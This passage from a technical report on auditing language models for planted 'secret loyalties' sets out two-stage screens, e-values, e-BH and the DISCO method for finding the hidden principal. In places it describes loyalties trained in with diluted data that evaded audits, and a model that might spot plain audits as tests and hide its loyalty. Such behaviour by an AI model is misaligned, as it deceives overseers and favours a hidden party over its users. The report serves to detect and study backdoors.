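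Another advantage of testing only the fresh data is that the error rate stays under control even if researchers choose the survivors arbitrarily, as Zehetmayer and Posch (2012) point out in *False discovery rate control in two-stage designs*. An auditor could add a name after an employee's tip, or drop a subsidiary whose parent company is already on the list, as long as the decision comes before the second-stage data and the correction counts every name tested.

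The first stage also doesn't need an accurate baseline rate. About 46 of the 50 famous candidates in the earlier example, whom the model favours in 20% of trajectories, will pass stage one. If stage two compares every remaining candidate with a matched control, the auditor will run extra trajectories on the famous ones, but their fame will not produce false flags.

Running matched controls only for the survivors also saves many trajectories. Estimating a separate baseline for each of 500 candidates took about 200,000 trajectories in one stage. With staging, the auditor can run 27 trajectories for each candidate, then about 193 for each survivor and another 193 for its control, for a total of roughly 43,000 with the same 83% power. The 50 famous candidates would add about 15,000. *Improved Minimum Cost and Maximum Power Two Stage Genome-Wide Association Study Designs* (Stanhope and Skol, 2012)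 reports a related gain in genetics, where allowing the proportions of cases and controls assigned to each stage to differ improved the cost advantage of earlier two-stage designs by up to 40%.

### Pooling the two stages

Testing only the fresh data wastes information. A candidate who passed stage one with nine favouring trajectories is more suspicious than one who passed with three, but the second-stage test treats them alike. In genetics, the usual practice was to treat the second stage as a replication and test it alone. *Joint analysis is more efficient than replication-based analysis* (2006), by Andrew Skol and colleagues, shows that combining the data from both stages gives more power, even though the combined test needs a stricter threshold.

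The stricter threshold is necessary because selection inflates the survivors' first-stage counts. An innocent candidate averages 1.35 favouring trajectories out of 27, but an innocent survivor averages 3.4. If the auditor pooled all 107 trajectories but corrected for only the 76 survivors, the flagging count would be 15 and the FWER would be 11% instead of 5%.

A valid joint threshold takes account of both hurdles. If the auditor flags survivors whose total count is at least 16, the probability of a flag is

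P(flag) = Σₖ₌₃²⁷ P(X₁ = k) × P(X₂ ≥ 16 − k)

where X₁ and X₂ are the counts in the two stages. For an innocent candidate this is 7.2 × 10⁻⁵, which gives an FWER of about 3.6%. For the real principal it is 88%, compared with 83% when the auditor tests the fresh data alone. The cost is the same.

A shortcut is to calculate an ordinary p-value from the pooled count and correct it for the entire original list. *Two-stage analyses of sequence variants in association with quantitative traits* corrects for all 3,205 genes in this way, although only those with a first-stage p-value below 0.01 reach the joint analysis. In the running example, the shortcut also gives a threshold of 16. It is slightly too strict in principle, because it ignores the requirement to pass the first stage.

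Pooling helps more when the effects are weak. Zehetmayer and Posch simulated 1,000 hypotheses, ten of them real, and carried the best 50 forward. With pooling, they found 25% more of the real effects when these were weak and 4% more when they were strong. The advantage also grew with the share of the data collected in the first stage. They also reanalysed gene activity in 72 cancer patients, with a third of the patients in the first stage and the best 100 of 12,625 measurements carried forward. Pooling produced 60 findings, compared with 17 from the second stage alone, though nobody knows how many of these are real.

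Their simulations also show that carrying forward a fixed number of hypotheses can inflate the false discovery rate. When that number was five or fewer, the rate for pooled data reached up to 11%, against a target of 5%. The first-stage cut-off then depends heavily on chance, but their formula treats it as fixed. An auditor who pools should therefore set the cut-off in advance, for example at three favouring trajectories. This makes the budget less predictable, because the number of innocent survivors will usually be between 60 and 90.

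Permutation is harder with two stages because randomly shuffling the first-stage data would change which candidates survive, and the auditor has no second-stage data for the new survivors. Thomas and colleagues describe a solution by Dudbridge that uses only the first-stage data, with part of the sample serving as stage one and the full sample as the combined data.

Pooling also means that both stages need matched controls, because the famous candidates' inflated first-stage counts now enter the final test. Pooling makes sense if both stages use the same well-controlled test. If the first stage is a crude filter, the extra five percentage points of power aren't worth the risk. Whether or not the stages are pooled, a flagged candidate still needs an independent replication. Thomas and colleagues stress that a two-stage study is a more efficient way to make a discovery and does not replicate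 it.

### Where to set the first cut-off

A lenient first cut-off misses fewer real principals but sends more false candidates to the resource-intensive second stage. In the table, stage one uses 27 trajectories and stage two uses 80 throughout. The final test uses only the fresh stage-two data, with the second cut-off adjusted to keep the FWER below 5%.

| Pass stage one at | Innocent survivors | Real principal survives | Flag in stage two at | Overall power | Total trajectories |
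|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 374 | 99.8% | 14 | 75% | 43,500 |
| 2 or more | 197 | 98% | 13 | 82% | 29,300 |
| 3 or more | 75 | 93% | 12 | 83% | 19,600 |
| 4 or more | 22 | 82% | 11 | 77% | 15,300 |
| 5 or more | 5 | 65% | 10 | 63% | 14,000 |

The most lenient cut-off is worse than a one-stage screen. It removes only a quarter of the innocent candidates, so the auditor must run almost 400 second-stage tests, each with a stricter threshold. The auditor has also discarded 27 trajectories per candidate.

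A strict first-stage cut-off of four limits overall power to at most 82%, however many trajectories the auditor runs later. But with only 22 innocent survivors, running more trajectories in the second stage adds little to the total. If each survivor gets 120 trajectories instead of 80 and the auditor flags at 15, power rises from 77% to 81%, and the total is only 16,200 trajectories. This matches the power of the one-stage screen with 39% of the trajectories, almost the same saving as in the 500,000-variant example.

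A cut-off of three is safer if the loyalty may be weaker than expected. At a favouring rate of 10%, the real principal passes a cut-off of three only about half the time, and it would pass a cut-off of four even less often.

In principle, an auditor could add a third or fourth stage, each with fewer candidates than the one before. The extreme case is testing after every trajectory, which needs different statistical methods.

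### A different signal in the first stage

The two stages can use different kinds of test, an arrangement computer scientists call a cascade. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea to a 2001 method for detecting objects in images, in which a first layer that needed little compute rejected the vast majority of negative examples.

Direct questioning is one cheap option for the first pass. In Lamerton and Roger's tests, its results were better than the pooled results for five techniques given earlier. When they named the principal but not the activation condition, direct questioning exposed the loyalty in 10% of completions for the 1.5B and 32B models and 17% for the 7B model. At a 10% rate, 30 independent answers have a 96% chance of including at least one exposure. Asking 30 questions about each of 500 candidates would cost about $14 at the lowest price per answer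 quoted earlier, excluding the cost of a judge.

The same filter would have done badly on the three models trained on more diluted data. Two of them exposed the loyalty in 3% of completions, so each had about a 64% chance of passing, and the third never exposed it. A second-stage test would also have to do better than Petri did at the same level of auditor knowledge.

An auditor with access to the model's internals could use activation probes, small classifiers that read the numbers a model computes while it processes text. *GateWatch* (2026) explains that because the model computes these numbers anyway, a probe can require much less computation than having a second language model evaluate the behaviour. It reports a stress test with 1,000 probes running at once, twice as many as a screen with one probe per candidate would need. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*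 (2025) uses probes as a first filter ahead of language-model monitors, though its probes detect high-stakes conversations rather than loyalty.

We don't yet know whether probes can find a loyalty. Lamerton and Roger did not test any method that looks inside the model, but they think such methods may succeed where theirs failed, because simple probes have detected other kinds of planted behaviour. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* suggests checking whether the model gives one entity a special role in guiding its actions, compared with matched controls. Such a role may be hard to distinguish from ordinary knowledge about the entity, and a loyalty that depends on a narrow trigger may leave a fainter trace.

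Even a weak probe can reduce the number of trajectories a screen needs. Suppose the probe's scores for innocent candidates follow a normal distribution, and the real principal's score averages one standard deviation higher. To keep the real principal 90% of the time, the auditor has to pass 61% of the innocent candidates. Running 90 trajectories for each remaining candidate and flagging at 14 then gives 80% power with about 27,500 trajectories in total. If the difference is 2.5 standard deviations, the probe works as well as the 27 first-stage trajectories, so the screen needs only the 6,100 stage-two trajectories.

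The first-stage signal must be high for real principals, but it should not predict which innocent candidates will score high in the second stage. Fresh trajectories remove shared luck but not shared causes such as fame. If a probe responds to fame, it will pass the 50 famous candidates, and about 45 of them will reach 12 favouring trajectories out of 80 unless the auditor compares them with equally famous controls. A high correlation between the probe and the final test across the whole list may therefore mean only that both measure fame.

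Biologists have a similar rule for filtering genes before testing them on the same data. *Moderated estimation of fold change and dispersion for RNA-seq data with DESeq2* explains that filtering is safe if, for genes with no real effect, the filter is independent of the test statistic. Its own filter, a gene's average activity across all samples, meets this condition. *Filtering, FDR and power* gives an example of a filter that violates it. One team first selected the genes whose activity differed most between groups, which increased its findings from 22 to 65 at a nominal false discovery rate of 5%. Laboratory checks on 33 of them suggested that the real rate was between 11% and 20%.

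Splitting the information between two stages can reduce power, even when the split is suitable. In studies of families, researchers can choose variants by comparing families with one another and then test them by comparing relatives within each family. Sha, Zhang and Zhang (2011), in *Joint Analysis for Genome-Wide Association Studies in Family-Based Designs*, argue that this may not be optimal and propose a joint analysis instead. Rohlfs, Taylor and colleagues (2007), in *One-stage design is empirically more powerful than two-stage design*, compared a two-stage family method with its one-stage equivalent and found that the one-stage method had more power, because testing fewer variants in the second stage did not make up for the lost information.

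### Loyalties that the first stage cannot see

The second stage cannot recover a principal that the first stage has dropped. If the first stage uses short, generic prompts and the loyalty appears only in long conversations with extremists, the model will treat the real principal like anyone else in stage one. The principal then has a 15% chance of passing by luck, and no amount of second-stage testing can raise overall power above 15%.

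Mixing activation conditions in the first stage helps only a little. If the 27 trajectories cover ten conditions and the loyalty shows under one of them, the real principal's average rate is 6.5%, and it passes the first stage about 25% of the time. An auditor who doesn't know the condition should apply the two stages to cells, as in the 5,000-cell example, and keep a separate count for each condition.

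An auditor could run plain Petri audits in stage one and save the realistic ones, which cost 18 to 29 times as much, for the models that stage one flags. The screen would cost about $130,000 to $230,000 instead of $800,000 to $1.4 million. But a model that recognises the plain audits as tests and hides its loyalty would not be flagged, so it would never get a realistic audit. Petri can also miss a loyalty that other conversations reveal. Lamerton and Roger's three models trained on more diluted data showed their loyalty in more than half of the test conversations that met the activation condition, but in only 3 of 300 Petri audits across all levels of auditor knowledge.

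The auditor can check the first stage by training several models to be loyal to known principals under varied conditions and counting how many of those principals pass. If all ten pass, the true pass rate could still be as low as 74% (the lower 95% confidence limit), and raising that limit to 90% takes about 30 passes out of 30. The results apply to a real hidden loyalty only to the extent that the planted ones resemble it.

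The first stage can miss fewer real principals if it uses two different signals and passes every candidate that triggers either one. If each signal catches 70% of real principals and their misses are independent, together they catch 91%. Two filters that both rely on short prompts will tend to miss the same loyalties, so a probe and a set of long conversations would make a better pair.

The most plausible principals can also skip the first stage. Sending 25 priority names straight to stage two adds only about 1,000 trajectories, but it raises the number of innocent candidates in the final test from 75 to about 96. The auditor then has to raise the flagging threshold from 12 to 13, which lowers power for the other principals from 83% to 78%. A priority principal whose loyalty is visible in both stages gains almost nothing, because the higher threshold offsets the benefit of skipping stage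 one. But if the loyalty is visible only in the second stage, the chance of detecting it rises from about 14% to 84%.

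## Adaptive testing and searches that invent their own hypotheses

In a two-stage screen, the auditor looks at the results once, partway through. Checking them after every trajectory can save far more trajectories, because most innocent candidates look innocent after ten or twenty. But an ordinary p-value assumes that the auditor fixed the number of trajectories in advance, so it isn't valid if the auditor uses the results to decide when to stop. The problem gets worse when an AI agent reads the results and decides what to test next.

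### Checking a p-value again and again

An auditor who runs 27 trajectories on an innocent candidate and tests once has a 4.4% chance of a false alarm. Suppose the auditor instead recalculates the p-value after every trajectory from the second onwards, and stops as soon as it falls below 5%. The candidate is now flagged if it has two favouring trajectories among the first seven, three among the first 16 or four among the first 27. Each of these has a probability of about 4.4%, but the probability that at least one happens is 8.7%. If the auditor continues to 84 trajectories, the probability of a false alarm rises to 14%. Across 499 innocent candidates, the expected number of false flags is 22 with a single test, 43 with repeated testing up to 27 trajectories, and 70 with repeated testing up to 84.

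Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that an auditor who keeps checking is certain to eventually reject a true null hypothesis. Extending a test because its first result was disappointing is a milder form of the same mistake.

### Evidence as winnings

An e-value is a non-negative measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. It is easiest to understand as the amount of money an auditor has after starting with $1 and betting against the candidate's innocence, at odds that are fair if the candidate is innocent. Fair bets have no expected profit, so a large final amount is evidence that the candidate is not innocent.

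In the running example, the natural bet is the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable each result is for the real principal and for an innocent candidate. A favouring trajectory multiplies the money by 0.20 / 0.05 = 4, and any other trajectory multiplies it by 0.80 / 0.95 = 0.84. For an innocent candidate, the average multiplier is

0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 0.842 = 1

so the bet is fair. After n trajectories, k of them favouring, the e-value is 4ᵏ × 0.842ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

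The auditor can check this number as often as they like because, by Ville's inequality, the probability that a fair bet starting at $1 ever reaches $1/α is at most α. For 500 candidates and an FWER of 5%, the auditor flags any candidate whose bet reaches $10,000 (500 / 0.05). This is the Bonferroni correction, but it now holds at every moment of the test.

The auditor also needs a rule for dropping a candidate, for example when the e-value falls to 0.2. Ten trajectories in a row without favouring are enough to reach that level, and 60% of innocent candidates are dropped this way. The standard approximation for such tests gives an average of 17 trajectories per innocent candidate and roughly 8,600 for the whole screen, but it ignores that the last trajectory usually takes the e-value a little below 0.2. Correcting for this raises the average to 18 and the total to about 9,100, give or take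 700. The real principal takes about 55 trajectories on average.

| Design | Average total | Power if the true rate is 20% | Power if it is 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stage, 84 trajectories each | 42,000 | 81% | 38% |
| Two stages, fresh data in the second | 19,600 | 83% | 43% |
| Sequential, give up at 0.2 | 9,100 | 82% | 56% |
| Sequential, give up at 0.1 | 12,800 | 91% | 68% |

The lower limit affects only cost and power, because the false-alarm guarantee comes entirely from the upper limit. An auditor with money left over can therefore reopen abandoned candidates and continue from their old e-values, which can't be done with a p-value from a finished test.

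The bet on each trajectory must be fair given everything that came before it. Running the same prompt several times violates this condition, so the auditor should draw a new scenario for every trajectory.

### When the assumed rates are wrong

The multipliers of 4 and 0.84 assume that the auditor knows both the baseline rate and the real principal's rate. If the baseline is wrong, the guarantee may not hold. If innocent candidates have a favouring rate of 6%, the average multiplier is 1.03 instead of 1, and false flags become about seven times as common. At 8%, the auditor can expect between three and four false flags in the screen, and innocent candidates take nearly twice as long to drop out. The auditor would also flag about 41 of the 50 famous candidates in the earlier example.

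Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, show that inflated e-values raise the bound on the false discovery rate only in proportion. If every innocent candidate's e-value has an expected value of at most 1.1, the false discovery rate is at most 1.1 times its target. This guarantee weakens in a long test because a small error in the baseline compounds. With an error of 3% per trajectory, an innocent candidate's expected e-value grows to 1.4 after ten trajectories and to almost 14 after 84.

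The auditor can avoid assuming a baseline by betting on matched pairs. As in the paired test described earlier, only scenarios in which the model favours exactly one of the two names count, and in those scenarios the model is equally likely to favour an innocent candidate or its control. At the rates in the running example, the best bet multiplies the money by 1.65 when the model favours only the candidate and by 0.35 when it favours only the control. With the same limits of 10,000 and 0.2, testing an innocent candidate takes about 72 scenarios, or 144 trajectories. The whole screen takes about 72,000 trajectories, with 84% power. A fixed design with a separate control for each candidate took 200,000 trajectories.

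A mistake about the real principal's rate reduces power but does not affect the guarantee. If the true rate is 10% instead of 20%, the auditor will usually lose money even when betting against the real principal, and power falls to about 7%. The auditor can instead split the dollar evenly among several bets, for example on true rates of 10%, 20% and 40%, and add up the winnings. The total is still a valid e-value, and it is never less than a third of what the best of the three bets would have earned with the whole dollar. Zhou and colleagues use a more flexible method, which estimates the rate from earlier results before each new bet.

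### Flagging several candidates with e-BH

The e-BH procedure, introduced by Wang and Ramdas, is the counterpart of Benjamini-Hochberg for e-values. The auditor ranks the K candidates from the largest e-value to the smallest, finds the largest rank k at which

e-value at rank k ≥ K / (α × k)

and flags the top k. With 500 candidates and a target false discovery rate of 10%, a lone discovery needs an e-value of 5,000. If two candidates pass together, each needs only 2,500.

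The proof is short, and it shows why dependence between candidates does no harm:

1. Suppose the procedure flags R candidates. Each of them has an e-value of at least K / (αR), so 1/R is at most α/K times that e-value.
2. Each innocent candidate on the list adds 1/R to the false share of flags. The false share is therefore at most α/K times the sum of the innocent candidates' e-values.
3. Each of those e-values has an expected value of at most 1, and there are at most K of them. The expected false share is therefore at most α.

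Step 3 adds up averages, and the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages even when the parts depend on one another. The step therefore still holds when candidates share scenarios, compete for the same contract or belong to the same corporate group. *A General Stability Approach to False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) notes that the proof also allows an innocent candidate's expected e-value to exceed 1, as long as the sum for all innocent candidates is no more than the number of tests.

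The proof also allows the auditor to discard names after seeing the data, for any reason. Wang and Ramdas show that the guarantee still holds if the procedure keeps the original K in its threshold.

This freedom reduces power. According to *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024), the actual false discovery rate of e-BH is often far below its target, so the procedure misses effects it could have flagged without exceeding that target. Wang and Ramdas offer a partial remedy. An auditor who knows an e-value's distribution for innocent candidates can multiply the e-value by a boosting factor, commonly between 1.3 and 10 in simple examples.

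The loss is largest when the e-value is a converted p-value. One valid conversion is

E = 0.5 × p^(−0.5)

which turns a p-value of 0.0001 into an e-value of only 50. To reach the 5,000 that a lone discovery needs, p must be 10⁻⁸ or less. Benjamini-Hochberg would accept 2 × 10⁻⁴, a cut-off 20,000 times more lenient.

With 84 trajectories, a p-value of 10⁻⁸ requires at least 20 favouring results, and the real principal produces that many 23% of the time. The likelihood ratio from the same trajectories passes 5,000 with only 15, which gives a power of 73%. An auditor who plans to use e-BH should therefore build the e-values directly from the trajectories. If only p-values are available, e-BH will typically be no more powerful than Benjamini-Hochberg, according to Wang and Ramdas.

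### Choosing whom to test next

So far the auditor has tested candidates in any order, each until it passes or drops out. A bandit algorithm instead uses the results to choose which candidate to test next. *A Bandit Approach to Multiple Testing with False Discovery Control* (Jamieson and Jain, 2018) describes one that always samples the candidate whose rate could plausibly be highest, given its current average and the uncertainty around it. After each sample, the algorithm applies Benjamini-Hochberg to p-values designed to stay valid under this repeated checking.

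If k of n candidates are real and exceed a known baseline by at least Δ, adaptive sampling can find most of them with a number of samples proportional to n/Δ². Sampling every candidate equally takes about log(n/k) times as many, so adaptive sampling helps most when real effects are rare, as in a screen. In simulations, the bandit needed at most about a third as many samples as equal sampling. The simulations ran Benjamini-Hochberg at the nominal 5% level, but the proof requires a level about 40 times stricter because adaptive sampling can make the p-values depend on one another. Jamieson and Jain think the need for this stricter level is mostly an artefact of their proof.

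Xu, Wang and Ramdas removed the difficulty in 2021 by using e-values and e-BH in the bandit setting. The guarantee then holds under any dependence that the choice of candidates creates.

An auditor using a bandit algorithm can't know when the search is complete, because some candidate may have a rate only slightly above the baseline, and no finite number of samples rules that out. Jamieson and Jain's algorithm can support the weaker claim that any candidate it has missed exceeds the baseline by no more than a certain amount.

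### Agents that propose their own hypotheses

A list of 500 names is fixed before testing begins, but the list of activation conditions usually isn't. An auditor could ask an AI agent to read transcripts and suggest when the model seems to favour somebody. The agent might notice that the model sided with a mining company in three conversations about water permits. Those conversations are poor evidence for the hypothesis because they prompted it. The agent may also have considered and discarded hundreds of other patterns without recording them, so nobody knows how many tests to correct for.

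Testing each proposal on new data solves both problems. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, built a pipeline that does this for two versions of a model, one before and one after some change. It works in four steps:

1. Group the prompts by topic, and collect answers to the same prompts from both versions.
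2. For each group, show a language model about 20 pairs of answers and ask it for one hypothesis about how the versions differ.
3. Give the hypothesis to a second language model, along with answers to prompts that the first one never saw. Without knowing which version wrote each answer, the second model scores how well it fits the description of one version or the other.
4. Test whether the scores separate the two versions, and apply Benjamini-Hochberg at 5% to all the hypotheses.

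The discarded ideas no longer matter, because only hypotheses that reach step 3 count as tests.

Pope and colleagues first checked the pipeline on differences they had created. They instructed one copy of a Gemini model to adopt one of 36 personas and ran the pipeline four times per persona, using only prompts about other subjects. Every run produced at least one validated hypothesis that described the right persona, as did 65% of the prompt groups on average.

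They then examined three real changes to open models. The table shows the average number of validated hypotheses over three runs.

| Change to the model | Persona statements (135 hypotheses) | Text completions about people and groups (50) | Questions about misconceptions (15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on another model's reasoning | 108 | 25 | 13 |
| Editing ten facts | 41 | 37 | 13 |
| Removing knowledge of Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

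The ten edits, one of which involved the capital of Albania, had some odd side effects. The model tended to drift into the politics of Albania, Belarus and the USSR, and it described entertainers as political figures. A conventional yes-or-no test had shown almost no change. The pipeline produced nothing from the persona statements for the Harry Potter model, which suggests that it does not invent differences where none exist.

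A developer could run this pipeline on two checkpoints, at about nine cents per hypothesis, to look for a loyalty that appeared between them, but it would probably miss a narrow one. If 1% of prompts meet the activation condition, the 20 pairs in step 2 have an 18% chance of including at least one example. Detecting the loyalty in step 3 would be even harder. Pope and colleagues measure separation by the probability that the second model ranks a random answer from one version above a random answer from the other, where 50% is guessing. A loyalty that completely changed 1% of answers would raise this to 50.5%, while their weakest validated hypotheses were at about 57%. They acknowledge that the pipeline may miss rare or adversarial behaviour.

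A validated hypothesis may also be only partly true. The test shows that the description as a whole helps tell the versions apart, but a description often combines several differences, and some of them may be wrong.

### DISCO

Madras and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, study the more general case, in which an agent searches one model for any behaviour that fits a broad instruction. The false discovery rates of 40% to 95% given earlier are for five search methods that used no statistical tests, with each method's rate averaged over all tasks. The methods ranged from asking the model about itself to using an investigator agent that kept a research log. On individual tasks the rates were between 8% and 100%, so an auditor can't assume that a method that is reliable on one task will be reliable on another.

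The first remedy was to apply e-BH after each method. The agent uses half its queries to look for hypotheses and half to test them. This brought the false discovery rates down to around the 10% target, although asking the model about itself still averaged 19% on the image tasks. It also cut true discoveries by 36% on average for the same total number of queries.

Part of the loss comes from having to fix the number of hypotheses in advance. An agent with 900 queries in batches of 30 can test at most 30 hypotheses, so e-BH has to use K = 30. If the agent uses several batches on promising hypotheses and tests only ten in all, the threshold is three times stricter than necessary.

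Using the actual number of hypotheses tested isn't automatically valid, because the agent's choices may depend on luck. Suppose the e-value for an objective the model doesn't have happens to reach 40 when the agent has tested only four hypotheses. At a 10% target, 40 is the threshold for a lone discovery among four. An agent that stopped testing after seeing this result would keep the false discovery. Without a high e-value early on, it would have continued testing and raised the threshold.

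DISCO (Discovery through Iterative Search with COarsened e-processes) lets the auditor use the actual number by limiting what the agent sees. Each round has five steps:

1. The agent chooses an existing hypothesis or proposes a new one. It sees the earlier hypotheses, how often each has been tested and a coarse label for the evidence, such as weak or moderate. It does not see the model's answers.
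2. If the hypothesis is new, an agent registers the statistical test and the baseline before anyone writes a query.
3. A separate call to a language model, which knows the hypothesis but not the results, writes a batch of new queries.
4. The audited model answers, and the test gives a p-value. DISCO converts it to an e-value and multiplies the hypothesis's running total by it.
5. DISCO freezes the hypothesis if its total has reached an upper limit (50 in the main experiments) or if it has had three rounds. In those experiments, it also abandoned any hypothesis whose total fell below 0.99.

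When the queries run out, e-BH decides which hypotheses to flag, with K equal to the number tested.

The guarantee rests on four assumptions. Hypotheses must freeze under rules set in advance, and the agent may see only the coarse labels. The distribution of p-values for false hypotheses must be known. Finally, the audited model must have no memory, so that its answer to one query does not depend on earlier queries. Under these assumptions,

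FDR ≤ α × A + K_max × H

where A is the largest average total for a false hypothesis that stays below the upper limit, H is the probability that a false hypothesis reaches the limit, and K_max is the largest number of hypotheses the agent could test. The second term can dominate. With a target of 5%, at most 30 hypotheses and one typical group of settings, A is 0.75 and H is 0.26%, so the bound is 12%. With a more cautious conversion from p-values and an upper limit of 200, H falls to 0.006% and the bound to 5.2%. The auditor can also calculate a bound after the search, from what happened in it. Madras and colleagues used this version in their experiments, where it held with a probability of about 97%.

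The DISCO experiments covered two text tasks and three image tasks, with 400 to 900 queries each. In the text tasks, agents looked for dishes whose recipes a model makes longer in French than in English, and for topics on which it doesn't hedge. In the image tasks, they looked for colours of cat a model prefers to draw, activities it shows as right-handed, and patterns it can or cannot mirror. A discovery counted as confirmed if its replication gave a p-value of 0.05 or less. One confirmed discovery was that an image model draws more orange cats when the prompt describes a gentle cat than an aggressive one.

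| Method | Confirmed discoveries per run (text, image) | Estimated FDR (text, image) |
|---|---|---|
| Investigator agent alone | 4.0, 3.5 | 27%, 53% |
| Investigator agent, then e-BH | 3.0, 2.4 | 2%, 10% |
| Round-by-round search, e-BH with a fixed K | 4.4, 4.1 | 1%, below 1% |
| DISCO | 7.1, 6.9 | below 1%, 1% |

DISCO made over 60% more confirmed discoveries than the same kind of search with a fixed K, and more than the investigator agent made with no protection. The gain varied by task. On the mirroring task, DISCO averaged 1.05 confirmed discoveries and the fixed-K search averaged 1.00. When a variant of DISCO showed the agent exact e-values and summaries of the model's failures, the agent did slightly worse on images and much worse on text, with 5.3 confirmed discoveries compared with 8.9. Hiding this information from the agent therefore did not hurt the search in these tasks.

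The confirmation step used the same agent and audited model as the search, so it might not catch mistakes in how the agent wrote or judged queries. Madras and colleagues also warn that a behaviour may appear only with the style of prompt that revealed it.

Most of these tasks had many real behaviours to find, whereas a loyalty screen may have one or none. A simpler rule, flagging any hypothesis whose e-value reached 10, also had an estimated FDR of 1% on these tasks. However, this rule does not guarantee FDR control, and it failed to control FDR in simulations where real effects were sparse. Among 499 innocent candidates, it could produce up to 50 false flags on average.

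DISCO adds little to a screen of 500 names, because the auditor already knows how many names there are. Its settings would also need to change, since a lone discovery among 500 needs an e-value of 5,000 and freezing hypotheses at 50 would usually end the test too early. DISCO is better suited to the stage after a screen has narrowed the list to a few principals, when an agent searches for the conditions that activate the loyalty.

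### One bet against the whole model

Zhou and colleagues ask more broadly whether the model fails anywhere. Their null hypothesis is that the model meets a minimum standard in every subgroup that makes up at least a certain share of inputs, 5% in their experiments. The auditor, human or automated, picks a subgroup, draws a case from it, bets that the model will do badly, then chooses again. All the winnings go into one pot. If the null hypothesis is true, no bet favors the auditor, so they can reject it at the 5% level as soon as the pot reaches 20 times its starting value, however they chose the cases and whenever they decide to stop.

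An auditor may need time to learn where the model is weak, and losing bets in the meantime would shrink the pot. The most powerful version of the method therefore splits the initial stake across many possible starting times, so that some money is left to bet when the auditor finds a weak subgroup.

In one experiment, the researchers degraded a simulated model's performance on chemistry questions. An auditor who knew about the weakness could reject the null hypothesis after 15 to 25 cases, while auditors who had to find it needed more. In another, they audited a language-model system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. Its agreement with human readers was 88% overall but ranged from 58% to 100% across categories. The adaptive auditor did not know the categories, yet it sampled the less accurate ones more often (the correlation between accuracy and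 sampling frequency was −0.84).

The framework has a second null hypothesis, that the auditor's strategy will find a failure within a set number of cases. Rejecting it means the model has passed this particular audit. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can usefully reject it before the auditor has examined that many cases. In their experiments, models with real weaknesses often passed when the auditor sampled by a fixed plan, because the plan rarely found the weakness.

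For a loyalty screen, a single pot that must reach $20 has an advantage over one that must reach $10,000 only if the auditor, or an agent, can learn where to bet. An auditor who has no idea whom to suspect must divide the first dollar among 500 candidates. Each gets a fifth of a cent, so the real principal's share has to grow 10,000-fold to be worth $20. If the pot did reach $20, that would show that the model favours somebody, and the auditor would still have to establish whom. Because of the 5% minimum, a loyalty that affects a smaller share of inputs does not count as a failure under this null hypothesis.

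## Why flagged effects are overstated, and how to correct them

When an auditor reports a favouring rate because it passed a threshold, that rate is, on average, too high. Every count is partly luck, and a candidate whose count was raised by luck is more likely to pass. This overstatement, called the winner's curse, makes a weak loyalty look strong, but it doesn't invalidate the flag.

In the one-stage screen, with 84 trajectories per candidate and a flag at 14, the auditor reports a rate only for counts of 14 or more. The average reported rate is therefore the mean of a binomial distribution with everything below 14 cut off. To calculate it, consider any one of the 84 trajectories. It adds to a reported count only if it favours the candidate, which has probability p, and at least 13 of the other 83 do so too. Averaging over all the trajectories and dividing by the probability of a flag gives

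average reported rate = p × P(at least 13 of 83) / P(at least 14 of 84)

For the real principal this is 0.20 × 0.872 / 0.815 = 21.4%. For a weaker loyalty with a true rate of 10%, it is 0.10 × 0.0686 / 0.0388 = 17.7%.

| True favouring rate | Chance of a flag | Average reported rate | Overstatement of the excess over 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (innocent) | 0.007% | 17.0% | all of it is luck |
| 10% | 4% | 17.7% | 2.5 times |
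| 15% | 38% | 19.0% | 1.4 times |
| 20% | 81% | 21.4% | 1.1 times |
| 30% | 99.8% | 30.0% | none |

No flagged candidate can have a reported rate below 16.7% (14 of 84), so the first three rows look almost the same in the results. A reported rate of 18% could come from a moderate loyalty, a weak one or none.

Flagged effects are overstated mainly because power is low. If the auditor runs only 27 trajectories and flags at eight or more, the real principal is flagged 16% of the time. Its average reported rate in those cases is 32%, although its true rate is still 20%.

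Geneticists usually work with z-scores, for which the formula is

overstatement in standard errors = φ(c − μ) / Φ(μ − c)

where c is the threshold, μ is the true average z-score, φ is the height of the normal curve and Φ is the area under it up to a given point. The denominator is the power. The overstatement is 0.35 standard errors at 80% power, 0.8 at 50% and 1.75 at 10%.

Real data show the same pattern. Jiang, Gill and colleagues (2022), in *An empirical investigation into the impact of winner's curse on estimates*, randomly split data from UK Biobank, a large British health study, into three equal parts 100 times. In the splits where a genetic variant passed the significance threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁸, its association with body mass index was up to five times its average over all 100 splits. The inflation was under 25% for variants whose smallest p-value was 10⁻¹³ or lower.

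*The projack*, a paper on correcting such estimates, describes a psoriasis study with about 1,400 patients and about as many healthy controls. A follow-up with 5,000 of each found weaker effects for all ten leading variants. The paper warns that researchers who take the first estimates at face value may wrongly conclude that a real effect has failed to replicate.

### Two sources of the bias

*Unbiased estimation of odds ratios* (Bowden and Dudbridge, 2009) distinguishes two biases. Significance bias comes from selecting results that pass a threshold, and ranking bias comes from picking the top of a list. The highest of 500 results tends to be an overestimate even if the auditor sets no threshold.

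Ranking bias matters most when several candidates have similar true rates, as in an inventory of a model's mild preferences. The company at the top of the inventory is probably one of the more favoured, but chance probably raised its estimate too. Ranking can also make an estimate too low. In one simulation by Bowden and Dudbridge, two variants were about equally strong and much stronger than the rest. They always took the first two places, so the one with the lower estimate came second, and that estimate was too low on average. In the running example, a single principal has a rate of 20% and the other candidates are at 5%, so nearly all the bias comes from the threshold.

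### Correcting for the threshold

The most direct correction uses a conditional likelihood, which asks how probable the observed count is given that the candidate was flagged:

L(p) = P(X = x) / P(X ≥ 14)

The corrected rate is the value of p that maximises L(p). For counts, this is the true rate whose average reported rate, as listed in the table above, matches the observed rate. A reported rate of 17.7% is corrected to 10%, and 21.4% to 20%. If the model favours a candidate in 17 of 84 trajectories (20.2%), the corrected rate is 18.0%, because a true rate of 18.0% gives an average reported rate of 20.2%.

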